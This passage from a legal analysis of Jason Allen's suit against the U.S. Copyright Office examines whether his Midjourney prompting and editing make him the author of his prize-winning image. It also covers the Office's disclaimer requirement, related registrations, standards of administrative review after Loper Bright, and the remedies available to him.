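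A magazine's picture editor may look through 600 frames from a photographer's shoot and choose one for the cover. Her choice may take more taste than pressing the shutter did, but nobody treats her as the author of the photograph. When a photographer chooses among her own frames, her authorship comes from having taken them. Likewise, Allen's selection adds to his claim only if he was already responsible for the expression in the pictures he chose from.

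*Cruz* is the best answer to this. If recognizing and capturing a good moment is creative, it seems arbitrary to say that recognizing a good picture is not. But the photographer's decision created the picture, since there would have been no photograph of the arrest if he had kept walking. Allen's picture was already finished and on his screen when he recognized it as one he liked.

### Whether Allen could only accept or reject

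Allen could use Midjourney's "variations" feature to ask for more pictures like one he had chosen. The Office overlooked this when it claimed that he could only accept or reject an entire image. In the *Zarya* decision of February 2023, quoted in Creative Commons' *Zarya of the Dawn* (2023), the Office had acknowledged that new prompts applied to an existing image "can influence the subsequent images."

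If Allen used variations repeatedly, his choices would have accumulated. Someone who picks one of four variations, asks for four more like it and does this ten times has followed one of more than a million possible paths. Dog breeders can similarly change a breed considerably over generations without designing any individual puppy.

There are two reasons to doubt that this helped Allen much. By the Office's account, he used the feature between writing prompts and accepting the final image, and nothing suggests he made a long series of variations. A single use would have given him one more choice among four pictures. He also could not specify what should change. Midjourney's *Variations*, a guide to later versions, describes a "low" mode that keeps the composition and colours and changes only small details, and a "high" mode that can change the composition as well. Users could choose between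 these modes only in version 5 or later. Allen used version 2, so he had to accept whatever degree of change the software produced.

Allen also told the Review Board, according to the U.S. Copyright Office, that he had "adjusted the scene" and "selected portions to focus on." These phrases suggest work on individual parts of the picture, but Midjourney's tool for repainting a selected area works only with version 5 and later. Allen was probably describing changes to the wording of his prompts, unless he meant cropping or his later work in Photoshop.

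The Office's claim is therefore too strong, but a corrected version would still damage Allen's case. He could accept a picture, reject it or ask for others like it, but he was always choosing among complete pictures. He could not change one dress while keeping the window and the singers exactly as they were.

### Prediction and control

In the *Zarya* decision, the Office reasoned that users do not control Midjourney because "it is not possible to predict" what it will create. One of Kashtanova's lawyers objected in IPWatchdog's *Recognizing AI-Assisted Art* (2023) that the Supreme Court requires a "modicum of creativity" and has never required an author to predict the result. The lawyer also argued that the Office should have looked at the person's input instead of the tool's output.

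The objection to requiring prediction is a good one, because a watercolour painter cannot say exactly how wet paint will run, and a street photographer doesn't know who will come round the corner. The Office now puts more weight on control than on prediction, and says that Allen's case does not require the court to decide whether an author must intend every feature. It cites *Chamberlin v. Uris Sales* (1945), in which a court left that question open and doubted that anyone could separate the intended from the inadvertent "in the work of genius."

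Someone can control a result without predicting it, by watching and correcting it. A painter who sees the paint run too far can tilt the paper. Allen also looked at each result and corrected his prompt, which is the strongest part of his account. But correction gives control only if it does roughly what the person wants and leaves the rest unchanged. When Allen changed a word, Midjourney normally made an entirely new picture, so fixing one fault could remove everything he had liked.

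Kaiser and colleagues propose asking whether a creative choice foreseeably leads to something visible in the work. This test requires more than luck but less than predicting the result. A photographer who crouches by the water for days to photograph a jumping fish would pass, because the picture is a foreseeable result of waiting there. Someone who presses the button at a lucky moment would fail, as would a user whose single prompt happens to produce a beautiful image.

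Allen used more than one prompt, and he could compare himself to a photographer waiting for a fish to jump. The comparison would be convincing if he knew what he was waiting for. The photographer recognizes the jump because she has been looking for it, and she has already chosen where to point the camera. Allen told the Office that the picture he accepted was similar to what he had intended, but also that he was attracted to it. Under this test, he would probably get credit for the general features he had been asking for, but not for the details that surprised him.

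People who give directions in words sometimes count as authors. Kaiser and colleagues cite a case about film of the *Titanic* wreck, in which a court treated the man who directed the camera crew as the sole author of the footage. They also cite *Gaiman v. McFarlane* (2004), where an artist drew comic-book characters from a writer's verbal descriptions. The court held that the characters were the joint work of both men, even though the writer's contribution might not have qualified for copyright by itself.

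*Gaiman* shows that a writer can contribute to a visual character by describing it in words, so the Office's comparison with an art collector understates what a description can contribute. But the case is an awkward precedent for Allen because the writer shared authorship with a human artist, while Allen has no human co-author and claims the entire picture.

### A narrow copyright

Even if the judge gave some credit for selection and prompting, he would still have to consider how much of the picture they covered. Courts have dealt with a similar difficulty in photography by recognizing "thin" copyright, which protects a work against little more than exact copying. In *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits* (2003), a photographer had a copyright in his advertising pictures of a blue vodka bottle, but he could not stop another photographer from making very similar pictures of the same bottle, because there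 are only a limited number of ways to photograph it.

Kaiser and colleagues consider extending this approach to AI images. A user could then stop people from copying the exact picture, but not from entering the same prompt and using the result. That fits Midjourney, where the user doesn't control how the software turns words into a picture. It would also give Allen most of what he wants, because the people he complains about copied the image itself.

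They do not recommend it, arguing that even weak copyrights can discourage other artists and that courts that always find some protection may never work out what makes an image original. A thin copyright also limits only what an author can do with his contribution, and Allen must first show that the expression was his. The vodka photographer had certainly made the choices in his picture, and his copyright was thin because those choices were ordinary.

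The way Allen frames his claim also weakens it. The Office quotes his motion as arguing that "at least some" of the finished image reflects his creative decisions. That may well be true, but the Office can accept it and still win, because its refusal depends only on whether more than a trivial amount of the image came from the machine.

### Tools that came later

The Office limits its argument to the software Allen used. In a footnote, it excludes the models of early 2025, with which a user can ask for one change and keep most of the picture. The footnote cites Ethan Mollick's March 2025 essay *No elephants*.

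The U.S. Copyright Office had already allowed for such tools in its January 2025 report by limiting its conclusion about prompts to the technology then available. But Midjourney users could repaint a selected area before then, so early 2025 is not a clear dividing line.

Midjourney now offers much more control over the picture. Midjourney's *Edit Model* describes a tool that changes an existing picture by following written instructions. Users can also supply up to four reference images, repaint chosen areas, or extend a picture beyond its edges. Crosley, in *AI Image Generation*, says the tool was released to everyone on August 27, 2026. Other companies have similar tools. In March 2026, Adobe's *Edit images using text prompts* explained how users of its Firefly editor could add, remove or change objects by describing the edit.

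The table compares what Midjourney users could do with Allen's version and with later ones.

| What the user wants to do | Version 2 (Allen's) | Versions 5 and 6 | Versions 8.1 and 8.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get similar pictures again by reusing a seed | Yes, roughly | Yes, closely in version 5 | Can fix the starting noise |
| Ask for variations on a picture | Yes, with no choice of strength | Subtle or strong | Subtle or strong |
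| Repaint one area | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change a picture by written instruction | No | No | Yes |

Midjourney once recommended short, simple prompts, but in a note on version 8 it told users that the model does best with "longer more specific prompting." This weakens one of the Office's arguments in future cases, because the Office can no longer cite a guide that discourages detail.

With these tools, Allen could have kept the stage and the window, asked for a different dress on one singer, and moved on to the next fault. Each request would have left a record of what he wanted and what changed. A long series of such edits would look much more like an artist's control over a picture than starting over 624 times does.

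When a user asks for a dress to be made red, the software determines how the red cloth folds and catches the light. Midjourney warns users who repaint an area that larger selections give the software more room to generate new details. The company also says that the software starts each new picture from random noise by default. An artist who makes two hundred small corrections may have a good claim to the features she corrected, but someone who asks for one new background and accepts it is in much the same position as Allen.

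## The disclaimer the Office asked for

The Review Board decided that Allen's application claimed too much because he would not exclude the Midjourney image from it. It did not decide that nobody can register a picture made with AI. The law firm Reed Smith's *How to navigate the distinction between AI-generated material and AI-assistive use* describes the refusal this way, but Allen's complaint is less accurate. Allen writes that the Office refused because his picture "lacks the human authorship necessary to support a copyright claim," but the words he quotes do not appear in the Board's letter.

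This narrower ground lets the Office admit that Allen contributed something to the finished image and still defend the refusal. But the defense still depends on whether Allen authored the Midjourney image. If he did, he had nothing to disclaim and the Office was wrong to refuse registration.

### What an applicant has to tell the Office

Section 409 of the Copyright Act lists what an application must contain, including the names of the author and the claimant (the person claiming to own the copyright). An applicant whose work builds on an earlier one, such as a translation, must identify the earlier work and briefly describe what is new. A general clause at the end lets the Register ask for anything else that bears on how someone prepared the work, or on whether copyright in it exists, who owns it and how long it lasts. A 1976 House report called this a "catch-all" that would let the Register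 obtain "more specialized information."

Under Section 410, the Register must refuse a claim, and explain why, if copyright cannot protect the deposited material or if "the claim is invalid for any other reason."

The Office reads these sections together with *Feist*, which limits copyright to the parts of a work that are original to the author. It concludes that applicants should claim those parts and exclude the rest. For example, a publisher who adds an introduction and illustrations to a public-domain novel must exclude the novel from the claim. The practice predates AI, and the Office notes that its forms had a space for describing the "new matter" in a work as early as 1909.

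Section 409 is a weaker basis for the disclaimer than the Office suggests. It lets the Register ask for information, and by October 2022 Allen had supplied most of what the examiner wanted, apart from his prompts. He had explained that he used Midjourney, sent in the unedited image and listed his edits. But he refused to narrow his claim. The Office needs section 410 to require that, on the reasoning that a claim to something the applicant did not create is invalid.

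Two court decisions support the Office's power to demand a narrower claim. In *Ashton v. United States Copyright Office* (2018), a federal court in Washington upheld the Office's refusal to register a work after the applicant would not remove a claim to text that copyright did not protect. In *Proulx v. Hennepin Technical Centers* (1981), a Minnesota court said the Register could require applications to show clearly the facts that determine a copyright's scope. Neither decision helps to decide whether Allen's claim was too broad.

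### How much generated material an applicant can ignore

Under the *Compendium*, applicants must exclude material they cannot claim only when the amount is "appreciable," or more than de minimis. The rule covers material that is in the public domain, that someone else owns, or that the author has already published or registered. Applicants do not have to exclude facts, ideas and direct quotations, which the Office considers trivial or obvious.

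Neither the Board nor the Office's brief gives a percentage. Allen's image did not require one, because the Midjourney image "remains in substantial form" in the finished image, but the Office acknowledged that later cases might be closer. A photographer who uses AI to remove a stray cable from a landscape presumably has nothing to disclaim, while one who generates a whole new sky probably does. It is unclear whether someone who replaces a few faces in a crowd would need to disclaim them.

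The Office also stresses that nobody could have recognized the generated material from the image or the application. This is a good reason to apply the rule to AI. Most people can tell that a new edition of *Pride and Prejudice* contains an old novel, but they cannot tell which parts of the finished image came from Midjourney. Allen similarly says in his complaint that examiners often cannot distinguish AI-assisted art from other art. He concludes that the review process is "entirely arbitrary," but this difficulty is a better argument for making applicants disclose what they used.

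### What Allen could have written

The Office asks for very little text. In a part of the form called "Limitation of Claim," an applicant can describe the excluded material and add that it was "generated by artificial intelligence." Applicants may give more detail in a separate note but do not have to name their tools. An application for the finished image might have contained these entries:

| Part of the application | Possible entry |
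|---|---|
| Author | Jason Allen |
| Material excluded | Artwork generated by artificial intelligence |
| New material included | Edits to the artwork |
| Note to the Office (optional) | The author removed flaws from the floor, a tower, the cityscape and the sky, repainted those areas, and used brush, blur and sharpening tools |

In July 2023 Allen told the Board that it would be burdensome for artists to list every tool and the proportion of the work made with it. The Board replied that it required neither. That answers the objection, since the exclusion in the table is only five words long. The drawback for Allen was that he would have had to admit those words were true.

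Allen might not have had to mention Gigapixel, the program he used to enlarge the picture. In June 2023 the Office wanted him to exclude Gigapixel's contribution as well. The Board did not consider the enlargement because Allen had conceded that it added nothing original, so the final refusal concerns only the Midjourney image.

With this limitation, the certificate would have covered Allen's edits. A judge would presume that copyright can protect them, that the copyright is valid and that Allen made them. The judge would not presume any of this about the singers, the stage or the window. Anyone who looked up the registration would also see that Allen had attributed the artwork to AI.

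Section 410 guarantees the presumption only if the claimant registers the work before publication or within five years after it. After that, the judge decides how much weight to give the certificate. If Allen first published the picture in 2022, he has until 2027 to register it and be guaranteed the presumption.

### How the reasons changed

Allen's application in September 2022 named him as the sole author and excluded nothing from the claim. In October the examiner told him that the registration could extend "only to Mr. Allen's direct creative authorship in the image." Eleven days later, he declined to limit his claim. At this stage the examiner thought Allen could claim some authorship, and the two disagreed over how much.

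In December the Office took a stricter position, writing that Allen "did not paint, sketch, color, or otherwise fix any of the deposit," although he had already described using Photoshop's brush tools. It also said that the image contained "inextricably merged, inseparable contributions" from him and Midjourney, and that he should have deposited and claimed only the human-authored material.

Taken literally, this objection would have made the examiner's offer impossible to accept. Allen could hardly deposit his repair to the sky without also depositing the sky itself. And if nobody could separate his contribution from Midjourney's, it is hard to see how a disclaimer could have done so. The objection would also rule out translations, which the Office registers, because a translator's words are just as thoroughly mixed with the original author's story.

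The Office dropped this reasoning in June 2023. It accepted that the Photoshop edits were human work with enough original authorship to register, and treated the finished image as a derivative work, a new work based on an earlier one. It now objected to the form of the application, because Allen had neither limited his claim to the edits nor excluded the AI-generated material. Allen says in his complaint that the Office accepted his edits in the first refusal. The Board dates the acceptance to June 2023, which is almost certainly right, because the Office had attributed all the pictorial content to the AI in its December letter.

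Allen then invoked fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission, to avoid the limitation. He called the Midjourney image "raw material" that he had transformed, and argued that the Office should register the entire picture whether or not the raw material qualified for copyright. The Board correctly answered that fair use determines whether someone may use a work, not whether copyright protects it. For example, an artist may paint over a copy of the *Mona Lisa*, but she gains no rights in what Leonardo painted.

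The final refusal in September 2023 kept the requirement to limit the claim but left open whether the edits qualified.

### Whether the edits would have qualified

In court, the Office has been more confident about Allen's edits than the Board was. In its January 2026 brief, it writes that he "likely could have successfully registered" the finished image, that it "would have issued a certificate" had he complied, and that it was "willing to consider" registering his contributions. Only the last statement matches the Board's decision, which said he could file a new application and explain why his changes "rise to the level of copyrightable authorship."

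The Board had reasons for doubt. The *Compendium* lists typical technical alterations that do not justify registration, including repairing faded images, sharpening, and balancing colours. Allen's four known edits are repairs, and he also used sharpening tools. If content-aware software generated some of the material used to fill the gaps, he would have to exclude that as well, leaving mainly his brushwork.

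The examiner and the staff who reconsidered the claim in June 2023 nevertheless thought Allen had added enough. They may have been right, because *Feist* requires only slight creativity. He would probably have received a limited certificate if he had accepted the examiner's offer in 2022, although an opponent in court could have argued that mending a floor is not creative.

### What a limited registration would let him stop

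Allen gives the example of a man in Australia who copied the entire picture into a new artwork. We can assume the man lived in Colorado, to avoid the question of whether American law reaches copying done in Australia. We can also assume Allen had a certificate for his edits.

Allen would have a claim, because anyone who copies the whole finished image also copies the repaired floor, tower, cityscape and sky. But the judge would have to ignore the singers, the stage and the window, and ask whether the man took a meaningful amount of what Allen added. The man could answer that an uncracked patch of floor is too trivial to matter. He could also argue fair use, particularly if his artwork was a comment on Allen's lack of copyright.

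Even if Allen won, he might recover very little. His compensation would depend on the harm from copying the edits, and people presumably want the picture for the opera scene rather than the mended sky. American law also lets judges award statutory damages without proof of a loss, but generally only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began. Allen had not registered his picture when the man copied it, so registering it later would not entitle him to statutory damages for that copying.

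Copiers could also avoid Allen's edits by starting from the unedited Midjourney image, which the Board's published letter shows next to the finished one. The table compares his position under a limited registration with his position if he were the author of the entire picture.

| What someone does | Limited registration | Allen is the author of the whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the entire finished image | He can sue over the edits, with modest prospects | He can sue over the whole picture |
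| Copies the unedited Midjourney image | No claim | He can sue |
| Cuts out a singer that he did not edit | No claim | He can sue |
| Paints a different space opera from the same idea | No claim | No claim |

Allen's refusal to disclaim therefore made commercial sense. The certificate the Office offered would have protected almost nothing that customers or copiers wanted. The Office calls his difficulty "a problem of his own making," which is a fairer explanation of his lack of a certificate than of his lost sales, since a limited certificate would not have prevented most of them.

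### *Zarya of the Dawn*

The comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* shows how much more a limited registration can be worth. The Office first registered the entire book, but began proceedings to cancel the registration in October 2022 after learning that Kristina Kashtanova had generated the pictures with Midjourney. In February 2023 it issued a narrower registration that covered the text and the selection and arrangement of the pictures with the text on each page, but not the individual pictures.

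Kashtanova can therefore stop someone from reprinting the comic. Someone who puts a single generated picture of the main character on a T-shirt probably does not infringe, unless the picture contains enough of Kashtanova's own editing. Allen's image, like that single picture, has no accompanying text or sequence, so once he excludes the generated artwork, only his edits are left.

The *Zarya* decision also shows that an edit can be too small to count as human authorship. The Office agreed that Kashtanova's changes to individual pictures could qualify, but it found the changes to the character's mouth in one picture too minor. Allen's repair to a crack in the floor may not be much more creative.

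Allen could fairly ask why the Office wrote the exclusion for Kashtanova but not for him. One possible reason is that Kashtanova already had a registration, which the Office was correcting. Another is that Kashtanova's lawyers claimed the whole book but argued that, if that failed, the text and the arrangement should be registered by themselves. Allen argued in 2023 for registering the entire picture, and kept doing so after the Office had offered to register less. If an examiner had rewritten his claim without his agreement, the Office would have registered something he did not ask for.

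### *A Single Piece of American Cheese*

In January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture made up of AI-generated material. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI company Invoke, started with a generated image, then repeatedly marked an area, had the software generate new content for it, and chose which result to keep. The Office refused his application at first, but reversed its decision after he supplied more evidence of how he had worked, including a time-lapse video.

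The registration covers Keirsey's selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated material, but not the generated pieces. It resembles the registration for *Zarya* in this respect, except that the arrangement is within one picture instead of across the pages of a book. Keirsey's registration is more valuable than a certificate for Allen's edits would be, because anyone who copies the whole picture also copies the arrangement.

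Allen says he too "selected and arranged" the elements of his picture. But Keirsey could choose where to add an element without changing the rest of the picture, which Allen could not do with version 2 of Midjourney. Allen also withheld his prompts, while Keirsey let the examiner watch the picture develop.

The comparison helps Allen in one way, because Keirsey did not have to draw anything. The Office evidently accepts that a person can create protectable expression by directing software and choosing among its results. The difference between the two cases is then one of degree, and it is not obvious how many separate choices within a picture are enough for copyright. However, a registration does not bind a court, and nobody appears to have tested Keirsey's in an infringement suit.

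### Registering AI-assisted work now

The Office's figures for such registrations are imprecise. In a January 2025 report, it counted "hundreds of works that incorporate AI-generated material." A year later, its brief referred to "thousands" of registrations for works "created using AI," but cited that report, which supports only the smaller number. The total may have grown, or the brief may also have counted works whose authors used AI but left no generated material in the result.

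Even several thousand would be a tiny fraction of the roughly half a million applications the Office examines each year. The number of registered works that contain AI-generated material is probably higher, because the Office depends largely on applicants to disclose it. The Office might well have registered Allen's picture in full if its win at the Colorado State Fair had not made the news.

Under the Office's March 2023 guidance, which it still relied on in its January 2026 brief, an applicant should first separate what a person created from what the software generated. The author is the person who did the creative work, not the software. The applicant then claims only the human contribution, such as the text of a comic, a drawing that remains visible in the result, or the arrangement of several images. If more than a trivial amount of generated material remains, a phrase like "images generated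 by artificial intelligence" is enough to exclude it.

Applicants who skip this step may get a broader certificate, but they risk losing it. Under section 411 of the Act, an opponent can challenge a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information that would have led the Office to refuse registration. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal court in New Mexico invalidated an artist's registration because she had knowingly failed to exclude material created by someone else. An applicant who conceals a generated image could lose a registration in the same way while suing someone for copying the work.

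Munck Wilson advises people who use AI to keep a careful record of their own contributions. Keirsey's experience supports this sensible advice. An applicant can use saved prompts, intermediate images and a list of edits to show which features came from a person, and these records are easy to keep.

The procedure is least satisfactory for someone who, like Allen, believes that prompting made him the author. He can exclude the generated image, which puts on record a statement he thinks is false, or claim it and expect a refusal. The Board expressly left Allen free to file a limited application for his edits, but an opponent would then quote the exclusion against his claim to the rest of the image.

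### Whether Allen conceded the point

The Office asks the judge to treat Allen as having conceded any challenge to the disclaimer rule. It says his August 2025 motion mentions the requirement only once and "makes no effort to grapple" with it. Munck Wilson's summary of the motion gives the Office some support, since none of the five main arguments it lists is about the disclaimer.

Under the proposed concession, Allen would accept only that the Office could require him to exclude expression he did not author if the finished image contains more than a trivial amount of it. He can accept that rule and still win, so he did not need to attack it in his reply. He could answer that he is the author of the whole picture and has nothing to exclude.

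The concession would hurt Allen if the judge took a middle position, for example that he was responsible for the general composition but not for the details of the dresses and the buildings. He would then lose under the Office's rule, because the details are much more than a trivial part of the picture. To win on partial authorship, he would have to argue that the Office should register a picture that contains some of the applicant's expression and let the courts decide how far the copyright extends.

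That argument has some merit. Photographers register whole photographs without excluding the sky or a sitter's face, neither of which they created. The Office would probably answer that everyone knows a photographer did not create the sky, while a stranger looking at Allen's picture would assume he had created all of it. Allen would also have been wise to raise the argument in his opening motion, since judges often decline to consider points first made in a reply.

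## What the judge may review and what he can order

Allen sued under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so Judge Martínez reviews the Copyright Office's decision rather than deciding from scratch whether Allen deserves a certificate. He interprets the Copyright Act for himself, but he has to accept the Office's findings of fact if the evidence reasonably supports them. The two sides therefore disagree about whether authorship is a question of law or of fact.

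### Reviewing the Office's decision

Under the APA, a court sets aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law." The U.S. Copyright Office quotes a 2022 Tenth Circuit decision that treats an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible, failed to consider the relevant factors, or made a clear error of judgment. The Tenth Circuit called this standard "very deferential," and the challenger has to prove the agency wrong.

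An agency's findings of fact need "substantial evidence," which means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. If the evidence fairly supports two conclusions, the judge must leave the agency's choice alone, even if he would have chosen the other. For example, the Review Board found that most of the form of a Midjourney image comes from the training data and the random noise. The Board had Midjourney's documentation and the pictures from the *Zarya* file as evidence, so the judge will probably accept the finding.

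The Office also cites a 2013 decision under which courts defer most to an agency on technical matters within its expertise. But the Office's staff are experts in copyright registration, not in image generators, and the Board took much of its account of the software from public documentation. This makes the extra deference hard to justify, though the Office may not need it.

Allen alleges in his complaint that the Office considered improper factors: hostile press coverage of his prize may have influenced the examiner, and the Office seemed to want to punish him for using a technology it found distasteful. His evidence is mainly that the examiner learned about Midjourney from the press and noted that Allen had not disclosed it. Any examiner would have had reason to ask about that. The judge is also reviewing the Board's final decision, which rests on legal reasons he can assess directly.

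Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time. The Office's lawyers can explain the Board's reasoning in their brief, but they cannot replace it with a better argument. If the judge found the Board's 2023 reasoning inadequate, the Office could not defend the decision with the fuller reasoning in its January 2025 report.

### The administrative record

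The judge normally works from the administrative record. The Office quotes a 2014 ruling by the appeals court in Washington, D.C., that a court should have "neither more nor less information" than the agency had. Allen demanded a jury trial in his complaint, but a jury would have no facts to find, because the Office has already found them. In *Olenhouse v. Commodity Credit Corporation* (1994), the Tenth Circuit told district judges to handle cases like this as appeals rather than decide them by summary judgment. Judge Martínez may therefore treat the cross-motions as ordinary appeal briefs, whatever their titles.

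Allen invokes three exceptions to the record rule. The Tenth Circuit has said these exceptions apply only in "extremely limited" circumstances. They allow a judge to consider evidence outside the record if the agency ignored relevant factors, if it considered something it left out of the record, or if later evidence shows its decision was right or wrong.

Allen can't easily argue that the Office ignored his prompts, since he refused to supply them. He might argue instead that it ignored how it had treated other artists, because an agency that treats similar cases differently may be acting arbitrarily. In the complaint he mentions Colleen Hoffenbacker, who used an AI tool to create images and then painted the pieces by hand, and he says the Office granted copyright protection for such works. But her case isn't very similar to his, because she did the painting herself.

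Allen has a somewhat better argument that the record is incomplete. The Board wrote that it relied on the Office's "knowledge of Midjourney" as well as on the company's description of its service. The description is in the record, but it is hard to tell what else the Office knew. Allen would have to show that the missing knowledge mattered, and much of it may have come from the *Zarya* correspondence, which is already in the record.

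The exception for later evidence could in theory cover an expert's tests of Midjourney's version 2, or Kent Keirsey's 2025 registration for his picture made of AI-generated pieces. But almost any new evidence tends to show that an agency was right or wrong, so applying the exception freely would eliminate the rule that limits the judge to the agency's record.

The Office has also gone outside the record, citing in its brief its January 2025 report and Ethan Mollick's March 2025 essay, both published after the Board's decision. The report is mostly about law and policy, so lawyers may discuss it without treating it as evidence. The essay is about what newer software can do, so citing it is harder to defend. But the Office uses the essay only to limit its own argument, and the judge could ignore it without changing the result.

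### *Loper Bright* and the end of *Chevron*

For forty years, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a judge reviewing an agency's reading of a statute first asked whether Congress had settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

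The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024, three months before Allen sued. The case concerned a rule that made herring fishermen pay for monitors on their boats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), the Court held that the *Chevron* approach violated the APA. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) quotes the 6–3 majority as writing that courts "must exercise their independent judgment" about whether an agency has acted within its authority. The Court did not end deference to agencies on questions of fact.

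*A 'Slippery Business'* (Battat, 2026), a law student's article about Allen's case, reports that agencies won 77.4% of the time when lower courts applied the old rule, *Chevron*, and 38.5% when courts did not defer at all. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of deference, since some judges may have chosen whichever approach produced the result they preferred, as Battat acknowledges.

The change also matters less to Allen than these figures suggest. The Office set out its test in a manual, the *Compendium*, and the Supreme Court had already written in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020) that the manual deserves at most the weaker form of respect described in *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), which survived *Loper Bright*. Under *Skidmore*, the weight a judge gives an agency's view depends on how thorough the agency was, how sound its reasoning is and how consistent it has been. The law firm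 Finnegan treats the weight of the Office's AI guidance as an open question.

The Office's view that an author must be human would carry weight under *Skidmore*, because the Office has held it for decades and courts have agreed. A judge could reasonably give less weight to its view on how much a person must contribute. The Office studied that question thoroughly, but its wording has shifted from excluding works made without any creative input to requiring control over the expression.

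### How each side describes the question

The U.S. Copyright Office argues that *Loper Bright* is irrelevant because the Board only applied "a settled legal standard to the facts." It relies on two recent Tenth Circuit decisions. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. EPA* (2025), the court interpreted a statute for itself but kept the deferential standard for reviewing the agency's actions. In *Sunnyside Coal* (2024), a workers' compensation dispute, the court declined to reweigh the evidence behind an agency's findings.

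In June 2026, after the briefing in Allen's case had ended, the D.C. Circuit gave the Office further support in *Bruce Munro v. U.S. Copyright Office and Register of Copyrights*. The Office had refused to register a sculpture that resembles a filament inside a glass orb, because the design combined familiar shapes without enough creativity. Munro asked the court to send his case back so that the trial judge could apply *Loper Bright*. The court refused because he was challenging the application of "undisputed legal principles" to the facts.

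The decision is unpublished and comes from another circuit, so Judge Martínez need not follow it. It also fits Allen's case only in part, because Munro had not challenged the Office's creativity requirement in the trial court and the appeals court would not let him do so later. Allen says the Office's test is wrong, starting with its origin in the Register's report on fiscal year 1965, so the principle is disputed in his case.

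Allen wrote in his complaint that the judge should give the Office's decision "some weight" but review both the facts and the law "with a fresh set of eyes." *Loper Bright* supports him only on the law. He relies for the facts on *Paul Morelli Design v. Tiffany*, where the court said that a jury need not follow the Office's refusal. But that was an infringement suit, in which a jury hears its own evidence. Allen seems to have been unsure of the argument himself, since he added that the judge should at least ask whether the refusal was arbitrary.

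The Office also claims too much. It quotes *Norris Industries v. ITT* (1983), in which the Eleventh Circuit deferred to the Register "in the interpretation of the law and its application to the facts." Deference on the interpretation of the law is very unlikely to survive *Loper Bright*. The Office has a better argument from section 410 of the Copyright Act, under which the Register "determines" whether material qualifies for copyright. Congress can still give an agency discretion over some matters, within limits that courts set. But a duty to determine whether a picture qualifies does not obviously include the power to decide what "author" means. Courts interpret the same word in infringement suits, often without the Register taking part.

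The standard is settled only in general terms. Both sides accept the Supreme Court's 1989 definition of an author, but *Thaler* left open to what extent a person who directs a machine must determine its output. On that question, Allen's description is more accurate than the Office's.

### Separating law from fact

The judge does not have to put the whole dispute in one category. The table divides it into smaller questions.

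| Question | Type | How the judge treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Must an author be human? | Law | He decides for himself |
| How far must a person determine the expression in a picture to be its author? | Law | He decides for himself |
| What did Allen enter, choose and edit? | Fact | He accepts findings that have substantial evidence |
| How did Midjourney turn a prompt into a picture? | Fact | He accepts findings that have substantial evidence |
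| Did Allen contribute enough to meet the legal standard? | Law applied to facts | The two sides disagree |
| Does the Act let the Office require disclaimers? | Law | He decides for himself |
| Was it reasonable to require one from Allen? | Discretion | He asks whether the Office acted arbitrarily |

Battat argues that authorship mixes law and fact but that law predominates. He compares it with fair use, where a jury may find how much someone copied and whether the copying hurt the market, but the judge decides whether it was fair. He would treat authorship the same way because judges are better than other decision-makers at interpreting a legal concept, and because people who worked in nearly identical ways should not get opposite answers from different juries or examiners.

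Those are good reasons for letting judges set the threshold. But Battat also lists, among the open questions of fact, whether Allen showed "sufficient control" over the picture. That involves both a question of fact, how strongly the prompts affected the picture, and a question of law, how much influence is sufficient. If the judge treats both as factual, he will defer to the Office on the threshold, which matters most.

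Battat adds that a factfinder would need to hear from Allen to learn what he had in mind. That would be true in an infringement trial, but here the Office was the factfinder, and Allen had three chances to give it his account.

Judge Martínez may be able to avoid deciding how much deference the Office deserves. A federal court in Rhode Island did so in *Bonazoli v. R.S.V.P. International* (2005), which Allen cites, because the answer would not have changed the result. Judge Martínez can do the same if he reads the Act for himself and agrees with the Office. That ruling would be safer on appeal because Allen could not overturn it merely by showing that the judge had deferred too much. Ruling for Allen would be harder because the judge would have to identify a legal error or an unreasonable finding.

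### What the judge can order

Allen's complaint asked the court to find the refusal unlawful, order the Office to register the picture, and award him his legal costs. McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* describes the suit as an attempt to force the Office to issue a registration. Allen may since have narrowed his request. IPWatchdog reports that his August 2025 motion asked the judge to overturn the refusal, and the U.S. Copyright Office says the motion does not appear to ask for an order to register.

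The Office argues that the judge has no power to make such an order anyway and could at most send the application back. The three decisions it cites do not quite establish this. In *Nova Stylings v. Ladd* (1983), the Ninth Circuit agreed that a court could not use a separate statute to compel registration, because the applicant could seek review under the APA. That leaves open what a court may order under the APA. In *Coach v. Peters* (2005), a New York judge wrote that the plaintiffs had cited no authority for ordering registration and that the court knew of none. In *Atari Games v. Oman* (1992), the D.C. Circuit returned an application for "renewed consideration." That shows the court thought this step appropriate in that case, but doesn't show that it had no alternative.

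In reply, Allen can cite section 410 of the Copyright Act, under which the Register "shall register" a claim that meets the requirements. The same section dates a registration from the day the Office received an application that the Register or "a court of competent jurisdiction" later finds acceptable. Congress evidently expected courts sometimes to find an application acceptable, although it may have been thinking mainly of infringement suits.

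Courts usually send a matter back to the agency, and the difference between that and ordering registration may be slight. If the judge holds that Allen is the author of the entire picture, the Office will have no obvious ground left for refusing him. If the judge holds only that the Office used the wrong test, the Office will still have to decide whether the picture qualifies under the right one.

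Under the dating rule, if Allen's original application succeeds, the registration will take effect from September 2022, when the Office presumably had everything it required. He could then seek statutory damages from people who began copying the picture after that date.

Allen is less likely to recover his legal costs. The Copyright Act does not let courts award costs against the United States. Another statute, the Equal Access to Justice Act, lets some people who defeat the government recover their fees, but not if the government's position was "substantially justified." The government could probably meet that standard, because no court had rejected the Copyright Office's view of prompts when it refused to register Allen's image.

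### Appeals and other applicants

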